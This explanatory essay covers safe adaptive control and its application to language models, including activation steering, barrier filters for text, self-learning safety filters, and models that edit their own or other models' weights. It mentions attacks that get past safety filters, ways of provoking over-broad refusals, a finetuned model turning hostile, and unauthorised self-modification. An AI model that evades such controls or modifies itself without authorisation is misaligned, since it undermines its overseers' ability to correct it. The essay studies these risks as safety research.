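Looking ahead fifteen steps instead of ten fixed the problem. With ten, each fallback on its own kept the real robot within 0.94 metres, but the two together let it stray as far as 1.11 metres. With fifteen, every configuration stayed within 0.68 metres. Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human operator, drive an urban course with a twelve-step rule. In three runs the largest deviation was 0.41 metres, and the fallbacks were needed about once per run. A decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at most,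 well within the 50-millisecond cycle.

These results support the design but do not prove it safe. The calculation guaranteed safety only with one step, and the team chose the larger numbers by experiment. If the robot later carried a heavier load or ran on ice, the calculation would not show whether fifteen steps were still enough.

### Switching between controllers that each work

The robot's violations with ten steps occurred when control passed directly to the faster fallback. Switching can cause trouble even when every controller is safe on its own. Ng and Kim (2004), in *Stable adaptive control with online learning*, give an example with two state variables. Depending on which controller is active, one time step multiplies the state by one of these matrices:

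*D*₁ = [0.9, 0; 10, 0.9] or *D*₂ = [0.9, 10; 0, 0.9],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Each controller is stable, because repeated multiplication by either matrix eventually shrinks every state to zero. But a state can first grow almost 39-fold. If the controllers alternate at every step, the growth never stops, and the state becomes about 100 times larger every two steps.

One remedy is a minimum dwell time, which keeps each controller active at least until it has made the state smaller than it was at the last switch. In this example, 63 steps are enough for either controller, whatever the starting state. A designer can therefore verify a list of controllers in advance, set a dwell time, and let a supervisor choose among them as conditions change. This is a safe form of self-change, but it limits the system to the listed controllers, and the plant may change in a way that none of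 them can handle.

Ng and Kim's method lets an online learner propose any controller, but a gate checks each proposal before it reaches the plant. The gate multiplies the matrices for the last *N* steps, with the proposed controller in the latest step, and checks that the product would shrink every state by at least a fraction *ε*. It then repeats the check with the new controller in the last two steps, the last three and so on up to all *N*. If any check fails, the old controller stays. Ng and Kim prove that the state then remains bounded under any bounded disturbance, whatever the learning algorithm, as long as the gains it proposes are bounded.

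All tests of the method were in simulation. In the alternating example, with *N* = 150 and *ε* = 0.1, the gate allowed a switch about every 140 steps and the state stayed small. A second simulation modelled a Boeing 747 in cruise, with a learner that kept estimating how noisy two sensors were. The learner had a subtle bug that could occasionally make an estimated variance negative, which is impossible. The design software then produced a controller that ignored all measurements, and the aircraft went into growing oscillations. With the gate in place, the faulty controller never took effect and the aircraft remained stable. In a third simulation, the method stabilised an adaptive controller that normally drove Stanford's autonomous helicopter into unstable oscillations.

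The theorem requires a linear plant, known matrices and a stable initial controller. Its bound on the state is also too loose to explain much of the good behaviour in the simulations. In the alternating example, the proof's formula allows a state more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as large as the disturbance. If the plant's matrices are uncertain, the gate has to check every combination of possible matrices over *N* steps. With two possibilities and *N* = 150, that is about 10⁴⁵ combinations, although Ng and Kim note that a much smaller *N* is often enough.

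### Shields for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learners improve by trying actions, so they need protection during training as well as afterwards. A shield checks each proposed action against a model of the environment and substitutes a fallback unless it can show that the action is safe. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a train that must stop before a given point. Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres per second, can accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared and brake at 1, and the shield decides once a second. If the train accelerates for one second, it travels about 20 metres and reaches 20.5 metres per second, and it then needs about 210 metres to stop. The shield therefore permits acceleration only if at least about 230 metres remain, and otherwise brakes.

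An automated theorem prover can check the proof and generate the shield's test from it. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) adds a test of the model, which compares each observed movement with the model's equations. While they match, the learner can choose only actions proved safe. When they don't, the algorithm lifts the restriction entirely and rewards the learner for returning to conditions that the model describes. In experiments this often brought the learner back quickly, but without any guarantee. Keeping the shield in place would not restore the safety guarantee, because the fallback's proof relies on the same failed model.

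Fulton and Platzer also describe a shield with several verified models. It discards each model that the observations contradict and permits only actions that are safe under all the remaining ones. If the rails might be wet or dry, the train has to allow for the longer stopping distance on wet rails until the data rule them out. The safety guarantee holds only if one of the original models is correct.

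### Shields that loosen as they learn

A fixed shield must allow for the worst plant its designer considers possible, so it can be very restrictive. Feng and colleagues instead let the shield relax as measurements narrow the possibilities. If the train's brakes are only guaranteed to deliver at least 0.5 metres per second squared, the shield must allow 400 metres for stopping from 20 metres per second. If measurements raise that lower bound to 0.8, it needs to allow only 250 metres.

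Measurements are noisy, so every new bound has some probability of being wrong. The designer sets a safety budget, which is the acceptable total probability of failure, and each new bound uses up part of it. Once the budget is used up, the existing bounds stay in force and the shield stops relaxing. The learner can decide when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements, but it may not base these choices on the measured values. Otherwise it could measure the brakes many times and keep only the most favourable result. For the same reason, it can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. Feng and colleagues prove that, under these rules, any learner stays safe with at least the chosen probability, provided that the model's other assumptions hold. However, if the budget resets in each training episode, the risk adds up across episodes. For example, 10,000 episodes at 10⁻⁷ each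 allow a total risk of 0.1%.

They compared learners in five simulated settings. The table gives the average reward after training and the average number of crashes an unshielded learner had during training. Learners with either kind of shield never crashed.

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train shuttling over a hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
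| Train on irregular track, accurate sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on smoother track, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Adapting the shield recovered most of the reward lost with a fixed shield. In the bridge task, a fixed shield prevented learning because the robot could never find out where it was safe to cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to walk along the river with its lamp on until it found the bridge. The simulated worlds satisfied the shields' assumptions, so the absence of crashes mainly confirms that the shields work as designed.

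Designing such a shield still takes expertise. The case studies required 32 proofs. Software completed 27 of them with little or no help, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user could do each of the other five in under an hour.

### Barrier functions with unknown parameters

Barrier filters can learn in a similar way. The idea of *adaptive safety* dates back at least to *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019), which set out to guarantee safety with an uncertain model. In the one-variable example, suppose *d* is a constant −0.2, which helps keep the state down. The fixed filter still assumes that *d* could be +0.2, so a learner that pushes upwards gets no further than 9.6. If an estimator shows that *d* is within 0.01 of −0.2, the filter can use −0.19 as the worst case and let the state approach 9.99.

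Recent methods give such guarantees without requiring persistent excitation. Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025) prove in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* that an adaptive controller can meet its tracking and safety objectives to within a buffer that shrinks over time to an arbitrarily small width. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) applies Parks's idea of deriving the adaptation law from an energy-like quantity, but adds a term that penalises closeness to the safety limit. The resulting filter always permits every action that the corresponding worst-case filter would. In simulations of cruise control, a wheeled robot and a drone flying through a narrow gate, it regained the performance that worst-case filters lose and never broke a safety limit.

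When a filter relies on a simulated fallback, an error in a parameter makes the whole predicted path wrong. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the prediction error can be and tightens the safety condition by that amount. If parameter errors change the plant's rate of motion by at most *δ*, and nearby paths separate at a rate of at most *L*, the prediction error after time *τ* is at most *δ*(e^(*Lτ*) − 1)/*L*. With *δ* = 0.1 and *L* = 1, this bound is 0.17 after one unit of time and 1.9 after three. A fallback that takes a long time to reach safety therefore requires either very accurate parameters or a wide safety margin.

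In one estimator, the error bounds shrink only while the signals vary enough. Otherwise, the filter remains cautious but safe. The approach assumes, however, that the unknown parameters are constant and lie in known ranges, and that the fallback works for every value in those ranges.

An adaptive filter can do worse than a fixed one if a parameter changes after the adaptive filter has learned it. Suppose the adaptive filter has learned that *d* is about −0.2, and *d* then rises to +0.2. The fixed filter allowed for this value from the start and holds the state at 10. The adaptive filter, still using −0.19, lets the state climb towards 10.39. The designer can add a change detector that restores the original wide bounds, but the plant remains unprotected against the change until the detector raises an alarm.

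## Control theory applied to language models

Barrier filters and fallback controllers rely on a model of the plant. Engineers can write one down for a train or an aircraft, but nobody has one for a language model. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) nevertheless argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier objects that most alignment research reports what happened with particular models, so its results are hard to generalise or compare. Researchers also work at many levels, from computer chips to regulation, without a common account of how their measures affect one another.

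Perrier proposes an Alignment Control Stack with ten layers: hardware, system software, AI framework, model architecture, training, behavioural output, interpretability, preference and reward, interaction among AI systems, and society. Each layer has its own state, measurements and available controls. For hardware, these include temperature and clock speed; for training, they include the weights and the step size.

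### A controller for the weights

Perrier illustrates the proposal with a toy model that joins the training and behaviour layers:

*w*(*t* + 1) = *w*(*t*) − *u*(*t*) + noise, with *y*(*t*) = *c*·*w*(*t*) + noise.

Here *w* is the list of weights, *u* is the correction that training applies, and *y* is a safety score, such as the toxicity of the model's answers. The list *c*, which Perrier assumes is known, gives the effect of each weight on the score. A linear quadratic regulator chooses the corrections that minimise a sum of squared deviations and squared corrections. The controller receives only the noisy score, so it estimates the weights with a Kalman filter, the provably optimal observer for a linear system with Gaussian noise.

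Suppose the model has a single weight, expressed as a deviation from its desired value, with *c* = 1, equal penalties, and noise of unit variance in both equations. The best correction then removes 62% of the estimated deviation at each step, and the filter moves its estimate 62% of the way from the predicted score to the measured one.

With just two weights and *c* = (1, 1), the score depends only on their sum. Noise can raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount while the score stays on target. Every row of the observability matrix is the same, so its rank is 1 however many weights there are. The filter's uncertainty about the difference between the weights grows without limit, but Perrier's formula assumes that it settles. A model with billions of weights and one score would have billions of such unobserved directions.

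For a real model, however, the developer can read every weight exactly from a file, so only *c* is unknown. As a temporary substitute for *c*, the developer can use backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in training, to calculate the slope of the score with respect to each weight, at the current weights and on a chosen set of prompts. The slopes depend on the prompts and change as the weights move. If a slope changes sign, the controller pushes in the wrong direction, as in the cross-wired reactor. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it gave hostile answers to unrelated questions. A developer who had computed slopes only on coding prompts would have had no warning of this.

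Perrier calls the linear score the simplest available surrogate and doesn't claim it describes a real model. The toy example shows what a proof would look like if someone could supply *c*. Most other researchers in this area keep the weights fixed and control quantities that change while the model runs.

### Which outputs a prompt can reach

In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) describe a generative model as four nested dynamical systems. Information passes between the positions of a text, activations pass from layer to layer, the text grows word by word, and the conversation grows turn by turn. A developer can read and change the activations directly, but at the conversation level a controller can only send prompts and observe the answers.

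In training, a language model predicts each next word from a correct text, but in use it continues from its own words, including its mistakes. Control engineers have long known of a similar problem, in which a model fitted to data collected without feedback can be very inaccurate under the feedback controller it was meant for. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that some training methods expose a language model to its own output, but that these methods lack the conditions, such as persistent excitation, under which control theorists can prove that the fitted model is good.

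Before designing a controller, engineers ask which outputs are in the system's reachable set, meaning those that some permitted input can produce from a given starting point. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) defines a language model as controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting prompt makes the model produce it almost certainly within a limited number of steps. Controllability depends on whether the user may choose one word, a whole passage or a series of replies. For safety, it is desirable only if the people steering the model can be trusted, since a user who can steer it to any output can also steer it to harmful text. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) reports that adding four or fewer tokens (words or word fragments) can make some of the least likely next tokens the most likely, so a low probability in ordinary use is not evidence that an output is unreachable.

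Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate reachable sets by sampling. They divide the possible values of some measurement, such as the formality of a text, into *N* bins, send *m* random prompts and record which bins the answers fall into. If a bin has probability at least *p*, all the samples miss it with probability at most (1 − *p*)^*m*, so the chance of missing one or more such bins is at most *N*(1 − *p*)^*m*. With ten bins, 528 samples are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every bin that has a probability of at least 1%. The calculation needs no knowledge of the model's internals.

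In the main experiment, three models with three or four billion parameters tried to write stories with a requested formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, the prompt stated the requested and achieved formality. Without examples, none of the models could reach the whole range within five turns. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could do so from at least 90% of starting prompts, but SmolLM3-3B could not. The models often overcorrected, following a story that was too formal with one that was too informal. Larger Qwen models did better, but without examples even one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for values chosen at random.

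Amo Alonso and Pavone suggest that regulators could use such results as certificates, but a certificate would cover only the distribution of prompts that was sampled. They overstate the guarantee when they write that it holds whatever the distribution. The method assumes nothing about the distribution's shape, but Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantee does not transfer to another distribution. If one prompt in a million elicits instructions for a weapon, the 528 samples would almost certainly miss it, and the estimate would place those instructions outside the reachable set. Finding outputs that rare with the same confidence takes about 5.3 million samples, and the guarantee still wouldn't cover an attacker, who doesn't choose prompts at random.

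### Steering activations with feedback

A developer can also change a model's activations directly. In activation steering, the developer runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones, and subtracts the average activations for the first set from those for the second. Adding the resulting steering vector to the activations while the model runs pushes its answers towards the second set.

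*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common steering methods amount to proportional control, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the error. Under a constant disturbance, a proportional controller leaves some error uncorrected, as the thermostat did when it left its house at 16°C. Suppose each layer adds 0.1 to the error and the controller removes half of the existing error. The error then settles at 0.2, where the amount removed equals the amount added. An integral term also responds to the sum of past errors. This sum keeps growing while any error remains, so the error can settle only at zero. The sum can also carry the correction past the target, so a derivative term responds to the error's rate of change and damps the overshoot. Engineers call the combination of these three terms PID control.

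Nguyen and colleagues treat the layers as time steps. They prove that, if the gains are small enough, the integral term cancels the part of a constant disturbance that steering can influence. They test the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The table compares their method with the strongest proportional method.

| Model and measure of toxicity | No steering | Proportional | PID |
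|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, classifier | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |
| Llama3-8B, language model as judge | 15.00% | 5.09% | 4.36% |
| Gemma2-2B, classifier | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Gemma2-2B, language model as judge | 13.42% | 3.23% | 2.90% |

Steering lowered Llama's score on a standard knowledge test only slightly, from 65.3% to 64.5%. Steering clearly works, but PID's advantage over proportional control is about as large as the variation between runs. The two toxicity measures also differ by a factor of about six for both PID-steered models. A controller that holds a safety score near its target therefore has quite different effects depending on which score the developer chose.

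The feedback in this method is also limited. Nguyen and colleagues compute the errors beforehand, as averages over training prompts, and then add the same vectors in every conversation, so the controller doesn't respond when a particular prompt produces an unusual error. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a PID controller that measures the error while the system runs, in models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. Its designers had to cap the strength of the correction because stronger interventions made the robot worse at its task. Like any controller with a limited actuator, it may be unable to correct a large error.

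Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a simpler form of run-time feedback. A linear probe reads a feature from the activations *h*, such as how negative the text is, as *ζ* = *W*·*h* + *b*. The developer sets a permitted range for the reading. If the reading is within it, the controller does nothing. Otherwise, the controller makes the smallest change to *h* that brings the reading back to the edge of the range. For example, with *W* = (3, 4), *b* = 0 and *h* = (1, 1), the reading is 7. If the upper limit is 2, the controller adds (−0.6, −0.8), which gives *h* = (0.4, 0.2) and a reading of 2. In tests, the method made Llama-3-8B's text less negative without making it less natural, and slowed a simulated robot without lowering its success rate.

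The arithmetic guarantees the probe's reading at that layer, but later layers may change the feature again, so the controller acts at many layers. The arithmetic also does not guarantee that the probe measures negativity correctly. A probe that reads too low has the same effect as the faulty sensor in the one-variable barrier filter. Fine-tuning often makes probes less accurate, so a developer who updates the model may have to refit the controller too.

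### Barrier filters for text

Other researchers apply control barrier functions to text generation. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes two designs. One removes candidate words that would take the text past a limit, such as a toxicity threshold. The other adds a single artificial token before the prompt and adjusts it to keep the output within the limit. For the second design, a toxicity classifier provably defines a valid barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights, under mild technical assumptions.

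*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies a barrier filter to a model's internal activations. It trains a small neural network to separate activations recorded during safe answers from those recorded during unsafe ones, and uses the network's output as the filter's function *h*. Whenever the activations leave the safe region during an answer, the filter corrects them using a formula instead of a search. Across four families of models and ten kinds of attack, the method substantially reduced the attackers' success and steered 58 to 79 times faster than the closest earlier method.

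The proof behind such a filter needs an equation for how the activations change from one word to the next. Tran and colleagues use the simplest possible one, in which the filter alone determines that change. In reality the next activations also depend on which word the model picks. The training labels are rough too, because the method applies an unsafe answer's single label to every word in it, including a harmless opening sentence. Tran and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if the learned barrier captures the intended safety property, and the proof can't establish that it does.

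An ordinary barrier filter also lets the score come arbitrarily close to the limit, where a small error in the model is enough to push it across. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) require a minimum distance *ε* from the limit. They build the filter around an energy-like quantity *V* that becomes infinite at that distance. One choice is *V* = ln(*z*/(*z* − *ε*)), where *z* is the current distance. With *ε* = 0.1, *V* is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 2.4 at 0.11 and 4.6 at 0.101. As long as the filter keeps *V* finite, the score can't enter the margin. They prove that the score stays out of the margin if it starts outside with a suitable rate of change. They also prove that the filter restores a chosen larger distance exponentially fast.

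Singh and colleagues state that their proof covers an idealised transformer (the network design behind most language models) in which the layers form a continuous flow. It leaves out separate layers, rounding and the random choice of words. It assumes that the filter acts continuously on the first token, with no limit on the strength of its intervention, and that its influence on the last token is strong enough in every state that may arise. They note that theory establishes this last condition for almost all weights at each state taken separately, so a developer still has to check it for the actual weights over the whole operating region. Their simulations used a small transformer.

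The filter also needs a smooth classifier, and many practical classifiers are not smooth. For those, the developer has to train a smooth surrogate and run the filter on that. If the surrogate's score is always within *η* of the real classifier's, the real score keeps a margin of *ε* − *η*. With a toxicity limit of 0.5, a margin *ε* of 0.1 and a surrogate error of at most 0.04, the real classifier's score stays at or below 0.44. If the surrogate can be wrong by 0.15, the guarantee no longer holds. This method soundly accounts for the difference between the surrogate and the real classifier, but not for the difference between the classifier's score and actual harm, for which nobody knows an *η*.

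### Filters written in response to attacks

All these controllers keep their rules fixed while the model runs. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) tests a system that adds new rules without changing the model's weights. It follows a pattern from software engineering in which a program monitors another system, analyses problems, plans a response and executes it. Incoming prompts first pass through a set of filters, which is empty at the start. The language model answers any prompt that gets through, and GPT-4o checks the answer before the user sees it. If GPT-4o classifies the answer as harmful, the system withholds it, and GPT-4 Turbo writes a new filter to catch similar prompts. Some filters look for patterns of words, while others block any prompt close enough in meaning to the one that led to the harmful answer.

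Slater tested whether the filters generalise by letting the system learn from 260 harmful prompts, freezing its 159 filters and trying 260 new harmful prompts. The filters blocked 178 of the new prompts, or 68.5%. GPT-4o caught 81 of the remaining 82, and one got through. Together, the frozen filters and GPT-4o blocked 2.3% of harmless prompts.

Slater then placed the system behind Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety classifier. Llama Guard alone had missed 41 of 520 harmful prompts, an attack success rate of 7.88%. The combined system stopped all 41, but the learned filters caught only five of them, and the fixed GPT-4o checker caught the other 36. The combined system also kept Llama Guard's false alarms, which affected 43% of harmless prompts.

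The learning therefore contributes less to safety than the headline figures suggest. Slater acknowledges that the checker alone would keep attack success low, and presents the filters mainly as a way to save time and money. A filter takes about 15 milliseconds and the checker about a second, but harmless prompts, which make up most real traffic, match no filter and still have to wait for the checker. All the harmful prompts were direct requests from one public dataset, so the 68.5% may not hold for attacks that use disguised wording or several turns.

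Like the reactor's drifting gain, the set of filters in Slater's system can only grow, unless a person switches some off. Each new filter may block some legitimate prompts. One filter, written after a request about picking locks, blocks any prompt in which "how to" comes shortly before "pick a lock", so it would also block a cyclist who asks how to pick a lock for a new bicycle. Slater warns that an attacker could send prompts designed to provoke very broad filters, until the system refuses ordinary users. He did not test that attack.

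### Harm, attackers and contracts

One possible objection to the whole approach is that harm has no agreed state or distance. A reactor two degrees too hot is closer to safety than one three degrees too hot. In text, deleting the word "not" from a safety instruction can make it deadly, while rewriting a whole page may leave it just as harmful or harmless as before. A user can also ask for a dangerous procedure in ten harmless-looking parts, and each answer will satisfy a limit on single answers. Classifiers provide an often useful number, but the toxicity results above show how much it depends on the classifier.

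Perrier considers the related objection that any precise objective encourages a system to exploit the gap between what is measured and what is intended. He replies that this problem affects every method based on optimisation, and that control theorists have tools for uncertain models and hostile conditions. The first point is fair but does not close the gap, and a controller that optimises a faulty measure more strongly may even widen it.

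Perrier argues that stochastic control doesn't require exact analysis, so language models aren't ruled out by being too large and too nonlinear for it. A bound on the probability of failure can be useful even without certainty. Such a bound works well for random disturbances. If one prompt in a million defeats a filter and users send a million ordinary prompts a day, the filter fails about once a day. But an attacker who finds that prompt can use it a million times. The bound still holds for ordinary users, but it doesn't apply to the attacker, who chooses the inputs.

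Robust control and game theory, which Perrier also recommends, deal with opponents by assuming the worst input in a stated set. The one-variable barrier filter did this for disturbances of up to 0.2. For prompts, the set is easy to state but enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰ ways to add four tokens to a prompt. An engineer can calculate the worst disturbance in a linear plant without trying each one, but nobody has a comparable method for a large language model.

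Perrier also suggests dividing the problem so that engineers could analyse the layers of the stack one at a time. Each layer would offer the next a contract, such as a limit on how much an error can grow or on the probability of a failure. But the contracts have to be tight. If each of ten layers can double an error, the whole stack can multiply it by 1,024. The contracts also have to hold when the layers run together. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that researchers have designed and tested every controller in their survey separately, although a new prompt can change the target of a controller inside the model. The switching example, in which two stable controllers together made the state grow without limit, shows why separate tests may not be enough.

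Such contracts already exist at the bottom of the stack. For example, memory chips with error correction can repair a known number of flipped bits. The most important contract for alignment would be between the training and behaviour layers, and would limit how much a given change in the weights can alter what the model does. In the toy model, *c* sets that limit. Developers of real language models still have to test each new set of weights.

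## Self-modification: systems that edit their own weights or machinery

In Perrier's toy model, an engineer writes a fixed rule for correcting the weights. In several systems built since 2025, a language model instead examines weights or code, sometimes its own, and decides what to change. This difference matters because the stability proofs of adaptive control depend on knowing the rule in advance.

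### The definition and its hard cases

Self-modification is a change to a system's parameters or machinery that the system chooses or carries out. Applying this definition requires deciding what counts as part of the system. Saving a note for later conversations is self-modification because memory is part of a model's machinery. Adding words to the current conversation isn't, because they belong to the model's state.

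| Case | Who chooses the change | Who carries it out | Self-modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning by a fixed rule | The designer, in advance | The system | Yes, in the weakest sense |
| An agent fine-tunes the model it runs on | The agent | The agent | Yes |
| An agent edits only its code or memory | The agent | The agent | Yes, of its machinery |
| One model edits another | The editing model | The editing model | Only if both are parts of one system |
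| A model writes training code for its successor | Whoever decides to run the code | The training software | Only if nobody outside the system decides |

The adaptive thermostat is a case of online learning by a fixed rule. The other four cases are harder.

When an agent fine-tunes its own model, the running copy keeps its old weights, and the new weights take effect when the next copy starts. It makes more sense to define "the system" as the deployed service, including all its later copies, because hardly any language model would ever have modified itself if the term meant a single running copy.

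Some agents change only their harness, which is the prompts, code, tools and memory that surround a language model and let it act. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that edits its entire Python codebase without a separate program controlling the edits. Changes to code take effect whenever that code runs, whereas a note in memory has an effect only if the model follows it.

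If a company lets one model maintain another by editing it, the product is self-modifying even though neither model has modified itself. Changes made through training code that a model writes are similarly hard to classify. The model has only drafted the change if a developer reads the code and decides to run it, but it has in effect chosen the change if the developer approves everything unread.

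doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that works inside another network's training run. It looks for what the network is failing to learn, then changes the data, the objective, the update rule or the network's architecture while training continues. The agent also builds its own tools for doing this. Whether this counts as self-modification again depends on whether the agent and the network belong to one system, but either way the update rule is no longer fixed.

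*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security lab Irregular in September 2026, defines self-modification more narrowly, as an agent changing the deployed model without explicit instructions to train, update weights or deploy a new model. This definition is useful for studying unauthorised behaviour, but it excludes a model that edits its weights because somebody asked it to, which poses the same control problem.

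### The proposal to restrict closed-loop AI

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a forum post, proposes a legal limit on AI that can modify its behaviour without a training process that has a human in the loop. An open-loop system carries out its plan regardless of the results, while a closed-loop system feeds its outputs back in as inputs. The author argues that an open-loop AI needs somebody else to improve it, which gives a person the opportunity to intervene. The limit would probably be a moratorium, aimed especially at AI systems that improve themselves or train other AIs. The author guesses, without a calculation, that it "perhaps makes us 20% safer".

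The author also raises several objections. The most basic is that no system is truly open-loop, because nobody can fully isolate a physical system's inputs from its outputs. For example, a frozen language model's answers may end up on web pages that developers use to train its successor. The author replies that designers can make a system effectively open-loop by having it ignore weak and unexpected inputs. That seems right, but it makes being open-loop a matter of degree, so a law would have to specify which feedback paths count and how much each may carry. Two open-loop systems can also form a closed loop when somebody connects them. And a model with frozen weights is open-loop if one looks only at the weights, but closed-loop if one includes its memory.

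The proposal also mistakenly treats feedback and self-modification as nearly the same thing. A thermostat with a fixed setting always runs in a closed loop but never changes its own rule. One commenter points out that factories have used closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, with limits on how fast and how far they may adjust the process. Removing the feedback would make such systems less safe, just as the simulated robot joint strayed far from its path without feedback. Another commenter would call a system closed-loop only if it receives an evaluation of its outputs against some objective. By that definition, a chatbot that only rereads its own text is not closed-loop. Restricting who may choose changes to parameters and machinery would address the concern behind the proposal better than restricting closed loops.

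### First steps in 2025

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model prepare its own training. Given new information, the model writes a "self-edit", which can restate the information in other forms, set the training options or call tools. Ordinary gradient training then changes the weights, but the model chooses nearly everything that goes into that training. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* compares this to a student writing a study sheet, and adds that the model can choose how fast and for how many rounds it trains.

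The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, changes only its harness. It is named after Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was useful, but it relies on test results instead of proof. According to *When AI agents learn to engineer themselves*, a language model proposes changes to the agent's own code, such as a step that checks its patches or a better way of viewing files. The system keeps an archive of successful variants so it can branch off from earlier ones. Its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose considerably from 20%. The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* improved from 17% to 53% on part of a revised version of that benchmark.

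### One model edits another

In November 2026 Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, left out gradient training altogether. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, along with practice problems and a limited number of test runs, and asked it to make the small model better at mathematics. Astra found that the model often got stuck repeating itself and never reached an answer. It then edited 0.016% of the weights. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, lists the results:

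| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Each layer of the model adds its output to a running vector of 1,024 numbers. When the model is looping, this vector shifts in a consistent direction, and Astra changed two layers to push it the opposite way. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* reports that the edit changed the output weights of 64 neurons in each of layers 15 and 19. Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, so the edit changed 131,072 weights in total. Finding them took 158 conversational turns and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service failure to end.

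Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, considers the measurement solid because the team released complete logs and an outside engineer rebuilt the edited model from them. But the edit reduced looping and added no mathematical ability. Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, improved only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The result may also depend heavily on luck. The team ran Astra only once for each budget of test runs, so nobody knows how much a repeat would differ. The edited model scored 48.1% on MATH-500 with a budget of 50 test runs, but only 14.1% with 25.

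How much of this required a frontier model is disputed. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a capable human researcher could have done all of it. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, goes further on one part of the task, choosing which weights to change and by how much. Astra spent about 8 hours on this part. Barry recognised it as a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Solving about two of these, at about a minute each, did the same job while changing an eighth as many weights. A fixed rule can therefore do the rest once somebody has found the loop direction. Astra's distinctive contribution was the diagnosis, which nobody has written down as a rule.

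Astra was much worse at recognising a behavioural flaw in the weights. In a test Maier describes, it had to pick out a model trained to flatter its users, and it failed all four times when it had only the weights. With access to the models' internal attention patterns, it picked correctly in all three pairs, which would happen one time in eight by guessing. This is too little evidence to justify relying on a model to inspect another's weights for unwanted behaviour.

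### A model edits itself

About two weeks later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* had a model, Qwen3.5 27B, do similar work on itself. The researchers gave it its own weights, a Python session and its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and let it run itself up to 20 times. The software blocked gradients and optimisers. The researchers then tested the edits on 490 problems the model had not seen.

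In one session, 80.5% of the practice answers ran out of space, while 96% of those that finished were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it often failed to stop. It compared its activations during finished and unfinished answers and took the average difference as a direction, *u*. It could then weaken what a layer writes in that direction by changing the layer's output matrix *W* to

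*W* − *αuu*ᵀ*W*,

where *α* is the fraction removed. If *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and the layer's output is (2, 1), the output's component along *u* is 2. With *α* = 0.05 the output becomes (1.94, 0.92) and the component 1.9.

To test an edit, the model answered the same practice problems with and without it, using the same random seeds, and counted the problems that only one version got right. Edits to late layers, where the activations differed most, usually made its results worse, so the model dropped them. It then tried layer 8 with *α* = 0.05. The edited version did better in three tests in a row, so the model submitted this edit. Accuracy on the unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

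The gain of 6.6 points came from a second set of sessions with an extra check. The researchers reserved some practice problems that the model could not read or use. Their software tested the edit on 256 of these problems and showed the model the result before the model decided whether to submit. The first eight sessions started from identical weights and differed only in their random seed. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

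| Session | Edit | Check on reserved problems | Unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong change to a timing setting in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | One direction in the last layer, *α* = 5 | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 5 and 6 | Changes to decay rates | +0.2 each | Withdrawn |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – | – |
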